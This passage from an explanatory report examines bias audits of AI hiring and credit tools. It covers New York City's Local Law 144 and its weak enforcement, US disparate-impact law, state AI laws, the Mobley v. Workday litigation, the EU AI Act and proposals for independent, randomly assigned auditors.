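Without these details, readers can't tell why a ratio changed. Suppose that in the first year an audit covers one employer, where the software selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.90. In the second year that employer's results are identical, but the vendor adds data from another firm, where the software selects 80% of each group (720 of 900 men and 80 of 100 women). The pooled rates are 64% for men and 48% for women, so the published ratio drops to 0.75. A reader would conclude that the software had become worse for women, although nothing had changed at the first employer and the second had no disparity.

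Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive run by the enforcing agency, a separate web address for each year's report, a version number and the exact period of the data. Readers could then at least distinguish a new version of the model from a new set of applicants. None of these changes requires new statistical methods or deeper access to the model.

### What publication has achieved

All this criticism draws on documents that the public would probably never have seen without the law. The law let researchers gather 116 audits, put the results into one open dataset and check the auditors' arithmetic. They could calculate the bounds for missing data only because the city, after public comments on its draft rules, made auditors report how many people they had left out.

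The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. Despite their objections, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino consider it an important step towards standard independent audits and a precedent for other places. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for complying with the law, so they have an interest in its survival. Auditors currently depend on data that the audited company supplies. To improve the law, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that the regulator pick a small share of audits at random, run the software itself and check that the data was genuine.

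The law may also have changed what employers do. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers in the city stopped using such tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the tools. A human recruiter may be more biased than the software, and no law requires the employer to publish the recruiter's impact ratios.

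Job seekers have benefited little. The law's supporters expected applicants to read the audits and avoid employers with biased software, which would push vendors to improve. But Wright and colleagues' students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit and often gave up without finding one. None of the 13 distinct reports they found explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

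### Enforcement

In June 2025, DCWP Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described an approach that put education first and said the department had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who receive no notice may never learn that software assessed them. Complaints were also getting lost, as the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, showed in December 2025. State auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Staff told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly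 broken the law, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The state auditors also repeated DCWP's review of the audits published by 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review covered only firms that had at least tried to comply and could not show how many others should have published one.

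In response, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the state auditors had identified. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors said DCWP had that power and rarely used it.

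Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026 and put Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, in charge of the department. Levine has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale. The note advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), an April review of the early cases, covers hidden fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged job seekers illegal fees, and does not mention Local Law 144. By October, Levine had set out a strategy for AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. If Levine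 applies that strategy to hiring software, an obvious place to start would be the potential violations that the state auditors found.

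## What regulators, courts and the public do with audit results

New York City makes employers publish impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio. Other discrimination laws determine whether a disparity is unlawful, and an audit can answer only some of the questions that arise under them.

### From a measured disparity to a legal finding

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.7. A Black applicant who brings a disparate-impact claim under Title VII faces the statute's three steps:

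| Step | Who has to prove it | What an audit can supply | What the court still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes the disparity | Applicant | The tool's selection rates for this employer's applicants | Whether the tool affected who got the job |
| The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Employer | The link between scores and job performance, if the auditor has both | How strong a link the law demands |
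| The employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact | Applicant | The disparity and accuracy of other models | How close counts as "equally effective" |

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most of the cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon company were non-white and most of its other workers were white. The Supreme Court held that the workers could not rely on this difference alone and had to show which hiring practice had caused it. Congress overrode another part of the decision in 1991 but left this requirement in place, as the Office of Legal Counsel points out.

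A frozen model is well suited to this first step because an auditor can run it on the employer's own applicants, at the employer's own cut-off, and separate its effect from the rest of the hiring process. A vendor's audit that pools data from many employers can't do this. Even a good test of the model doesn't show how recruiters used its output. If they ignored the recommendations and interviewed 10% of each group, the tool caused no disparity in interviews.

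At the second step, the employer needs evidence that the test is related to the job. The Uniform Guidelines recognise three kinds: a study showing that scores predict performance, a test that samples the work itself (such as a typing test for a typist), and proof that the test measures a trait that matters for the job. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34, 19 and 25 "essential" documentation requirements for the three kinds and considers them far too burdensome. An audit of selection rates includes none of this evidence, and sometimes the employer has none either. Burrows cites a 2021 settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully.

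The third step often depends on small differences. Suppose an auditor finds that dropping one input would raise the impact ratio from 0.7 to 0.85 and reduce sales by the people hired by an estimated 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1% gain to a 5% loss. The employer can argue that the alternative is worse, and the applicant can argue that nobody has shown a difference. The applicant has the burden of proof, so the uncertainty favours the employer. The Office of Legal Counsel would reject any alternative whose cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. More data would narrow the interval, but a court would still have to decide whether a 2% loss is too much to ask of the employer.

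Mortgage lenders face a similar sequence under the Fair Housing Act. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims but required plaintiffs to show that a policy caused the disparity, and let defendants explain the valid interest the policy serves. A lender might show that its score predicts default. An auditor with the repayment records could then check whether another score predicts default equally well with a smaller disparity.

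In age discrimination claims, an employer can instead defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it doesn't have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

In April 2024, nine federal departments and agencies declared that existing law applies to automated systems just as it does to other practices. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) listed unrepresentative data, opaque models and careless deployment as possible sources of unlawful discrimination. A year later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs the government to stop pursuing disparate-impact liability. Federal agencies have since withdrawn from this kind of enforcement:

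- **December 2025:** the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.
- **June 2026:** the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that commits it to the order, according to the news site K-12 Dive. Five days later, the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on Title VII.
- **July 2026:** the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, as the employment law firm Ogletree notes. The Education Department stopped treating unintentional disparities between groups of students as discrimination, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
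- **August 2026:** the trade press covered a similar decision by the Federal Trade Commission, including Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Title VII remains in force after these actions. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that the June opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Applicants can still sue, but they have lost the help of an agency that can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins. A private plaintiff has to find a lawyer, survive a motion to dismiss and then argue for access to the data.

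Paired tests keep their full legal value because they provide evidence of disparate treatment, which the administration still opposes. They may also support claims by white or male applicants. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups face no extra burden under Title VII. Most of the recent language models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black or female names, so an employer that relies on such a model could face a claim from a white or male applicant.

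The Office of Legal Counsel also accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intent. Three annual audits with the same low ratio would show that an employer knew about a disparity. Knowledge alone would not prove intent, which here means adopting a practice at least partly because of its effect on a group, but it could support other evidence.

The opinion also contains an argument against routine auditing. Employers often can't know whether a practice has an adverse impact until they study it, so in the Office's view the Guidelines bring race into the evaluation of nearly every practice and push employers towards quotas. Burrows replies that the law protects all groups equally and forbids only unjustified disparities, so employers can still use job-related requirements. She also objects to the opinion's reliance on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting rights case about drawing an electoral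 district by race.

The pressure that worries the Office is strongest when an employer has already seen the results of identifiable people, as New Haven had in *Ricci*, and weaker when an auditor tests a model before anyone has applied. The Supreme Court said in *Ricci* that an employer designing a test may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity, so auditing a model before deployment is legally safer than correcting its results afterwards.

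### Where state law requires or rewards testing

State legislatures and regulators have meanwhile extended discrimination law to AI. They give testing quite different roles:

| State | Start date | Does the law require testing? | Role of a test in a discrimination case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 October 2025 | No | Evidence for either side, as is the lack of a test |
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | No | Ordinary evidence, with no special status |
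| Connecticut | 1 October 2027 | No | Evidence that a court may consider |
| Colorado (2024 text) | Postponed to 30 June 2026 | Yes, through yearly assessments and reviews | Part of a legal defence |

California's rules apply existing employment law to automated decisions. Courts may consider how good, recent and broad an employer's anti-bias testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.6 and does nothing may therefore create evidence against itself. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, July 2026) reported that state lawmakers were also advancing bills with testing requirements for employers and developers.

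Illinois forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intended it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a briefing by two lawyers at a firm that advises employers. The law also bans using postal codes as a proxy for protected groups and requires employers to tell workers about the AI, though in June 2026 the state postponed its rules on how to tell them. Because liability depends on effects, both sides in a case will want the selection rates, even though no employer has to calculate them in advance.

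Connecticut's law requires notice instead of audits. An employer can't defend itself by saying that software made the decision, but a court or the state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account.

Colorado's 2024 law went furthest. As passed, it required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, assess each system's impact, and check every year that it was not discriminating. Deployers that complied would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. A company that found a violation through its own testing and fixed it would also have a defence if it followed a recognised risk-management framework. In August 2025 lawmakers moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, which gave them another session to revise the law. An employer would have to check the current statute before relying on either protection.

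In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, singling out Colorado's. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so employers must still follow these laws unless Congress or a court intervenes.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that every application failed. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), one of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

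The court has not decided whether any Workday tool discriminates. Its main rulings concern who may sue and over what:

- In May 2025 it let people aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as low. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance that it later deleted.
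- In March 2026 it let disparate-impact claims proceed, according to Mealey's' *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026).
- In June 2026 it let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. It also allowed a disability claim by a woman with asthma who had survived cancer, HR Dive reports. She alleges that the screening picked up patterns of medical leave and treatment.

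At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The plaintiffs need evidence to go further, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused them two of the most useful kinds. Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise the order in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

The plaintiffs had asked for Workday's own bias tests, including the data, code and results. Workday replied that its lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, and the judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the tests. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, she relied on an earlier case that distinguished raw data, which is not privileged, from a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse it, which can reveal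 legal thinking. The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by publicising its testing and by sharing data on one tool with an external auditor. The judge denied their request, and the district judge upheld her order in June.

The plaintiffs had also asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. Under Workday's standard contract, customers own their data, so the judge found that Workday did not control the data, as the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) explains. The plaintiffs therefore have to ask each employer, and some employers have told them to ask Workday.

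The judge did order Workday to hand over the reports it files with the government on the make-up of its workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. The reports count employees by race and sex but include no data on applicants, so they can't show whom the tools rejected. Future plaintiffs may not have even these reports, since the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish them.

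Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep confidential tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulatory compliance. This is sensible for a defendant, but it means a company could publish a mild result from a pooled audit while its lawyers hold a worse one. However, a company that argues in court that its tests found no bias risks having to disclose them. An employer in California or Connecticut that wants credit for its testing would face the same risk.

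The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the case involves three tools built by two companies, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

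Workday makes one argument that an audit could test directly. It says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the tools and from nearly 500 that had not. These reports can't show whether the tools affected outcomes, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. An audit could compare selection rates instead. Suppose employers without the tools select 12% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones, while employers with them select 12% and 7%. The tools might then account for 3 points of the 5-point gap, if the two sets of employers are otherwise alike. Data from the same employers before and after they switched a tool on would allow a better comparison.

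A stored copy of each model would also help the court decide whether thousands of people can sue together. An auditor could run the same applications through the tools under many customers' settings. If older applicants did worse under nearly all of those settings, the plaintiffs would have evidence that applies to the whole group. If the gap appeared under only a few, Workday would have a stronger argument for deciding the claims separately. No ruling so far has relied on such a test.

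### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to test each system against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. Providers must also examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act does not prescribe a metric or threshold, so one provider may compare selection rates while another compares the share of mistaken flags. In Amsterdam, those two measures gave opposite results.

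Under the EU AI Act, providers of hiring and credit systems assess their own compliance. An outside body takes part in assessing some biometric systems, and often AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These are mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, criticise the Act for encouraging deployers to involve affected groups "where appropriate" instead of requiring it.

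Outsiders will see little of this work. Most providers must put their instructions for use in a public database, and the instructions must include the system's performance for particular groups "when appropriate". Regulators can demand the technical documentation, the training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request the documentation and, if it is not enough, ask for a test of the system, but independent researchers have no right to do either.

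The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ragnedda and Ruiu reported in August 2026 that a political agreement had postponed them while the EU completes standards and guidance.

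People who suspect discrimination can meanwhile rely on older EU law, under which secrecy can count against an employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that if employees could not understand a pay system and women earned less on average under it, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. A similar approach to hiring software would give employers a reason to obtain audits and disclose them.

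### How narrow results become broad claims

Workday says in its public "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests its tools for bias. The magistrate judge held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not oblige Workday to reveal them, so a customer can know about the tests without seeing the results.

Some vendors presented an audit under New York City's law as proof that their software had no bias. An accurate claim would be much more limited, such as "In March 2026, version 4.2 recommended men and women at rates within 3 points of each other, at a cut-off of 70, among 4,000 applicants for warehouse jobs." Readers would then know that the audit did not cover race, disability, office jobs or version 4.3.

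A finding of "no significant disparity" can mislead, because an audit of 100 men and 100 women will usually miss a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%. A vendor that shortens such a result to "bias-free" is claiming that no disparity exists, when the audit only failed to find a significant one.

Press reports can overstate audit results. PYMNTS wrote that about 40,000 more applications from "qualified" Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the hiring platform in the Stanford study had recommended all groups equally. The number matches the count by Bommasani and colleagues, but the pymetrics data contained no measure of whether anyone was qualified. By adding the word, PYMNTS presented a disparity in recommendations as a finding that the software had turned away suitable people.

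Reports of court rulings have similar problems. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that she read the March 2026 order because the articles about it made no sense to her. She concluded that the order had changed very little.

There is hardly any evidence that applicants use published audits. The students who searched for them in New York often gave up, and none of the reports they found would have helped someone decide whether to apply. Applicants may not even know whether a tool assessed them. In the Workday case, fewer than one in five of the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on a disputed tool, by Workday's count. From October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to disclose a tool's trade name, which would at least let applicants look for the right audit.

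### Whether audits legitimise the wrong system

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that a technically sound audit can lend authority to a system with an unjust purpose. Their example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on comparably ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. According to a 2019 study in *Science*, a closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

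An auditor who accepted cost as the right target could have approved this algorithm, because it predicted cost well. A paired test would have found no difference, since the algorithm did not use race. Ragnedda and Ruiu call the wider risk "bias laundering", in which an organisation makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn that choice into a technical target, and the result reaches the public with an auditor's approval. They add that even a statistically balanced system can serve a punitive welfare policy or a form of surveillance that nobody should have automated.

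One proposal would have audits cover four more questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. An auditor would have to record which alternatives the organisation considered, including not using AI.

Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors have no mandate to decide public policy, but argue that choosing what a system should predict is already a policy decision, which auditors can expose without making it themselves. This seems right for the health algorithm, where the auditor needs only to ask why cost is used to measure need. It is harder to apply to a welfare-fraud model, where the dispute may be about whether the city should investigate so many people at all. Auditors can report how many innocent people the model flags, but voters and their representatives have to decide how many are acceptable.

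The health algorithm also supports the case for measurement. Researchers discovered the flaw by comparing the scores with patients' actual illnesses, which revealed what the algorithm had been built to predict and gave critics figures to cite. Measurement also helped end Amsterdam's welfare model, after the pilot showed that it was biased and hardly better at finding problems. Without those figures, the city could have kept describing the model as fair and effective.

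Audits are most likely to legitimise a bad system when the audited organisation chooses the target and the measure, and the public sees only the verdict. If the auditor publishes the counts and explains what the system predicts, critics can use the audit to argue that the system should not exist.

### Who pays and who selects the auditor

Ragnedda and Ruiu warn against letting a provider define the benchmark, select the evidence and decide what counts as success. Workday's lawyers, for example, chose the data for its confidential tests. Such tests may be useful as legal advice, but they can't assure anyone outside the company.

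Financial auditing has dealt with this conflict of interest for longer. Companies pay the firms that check their accounts, and before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from it. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 left companies paying for their own audits but barred auditors of US public companies from selling many other services to the same clients. It also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

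These reforms would not transfer easily to discrimination audits. Financial auditors work to detailed common standards, whereas discrimination auditors in New York could not agree on how to calculate an impact ratio. Financial audits also serve investors, who can vote on the company's directors, while rejected applicants have no say in who audits the software that rejected them.

Better evidence on how auditors are paid comes from pollution control. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat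 some measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

A regulator could organise discrimination audits in the same way. Employers would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign auditors from an approved list, and a second auditor would repeat a sample of the tests. Ragnedda and Ruiu also suggest that regulators approve auditors, set minimum methods, require disclosure of financial ties and order a new assessment after a major change. Repeating a test should cost less for a frozen model than for a factory chimney, where emissions vary from day to day. If the first auditor stores the test cases and records the model version and settings, the second can rerun the cases and check whether the results match.
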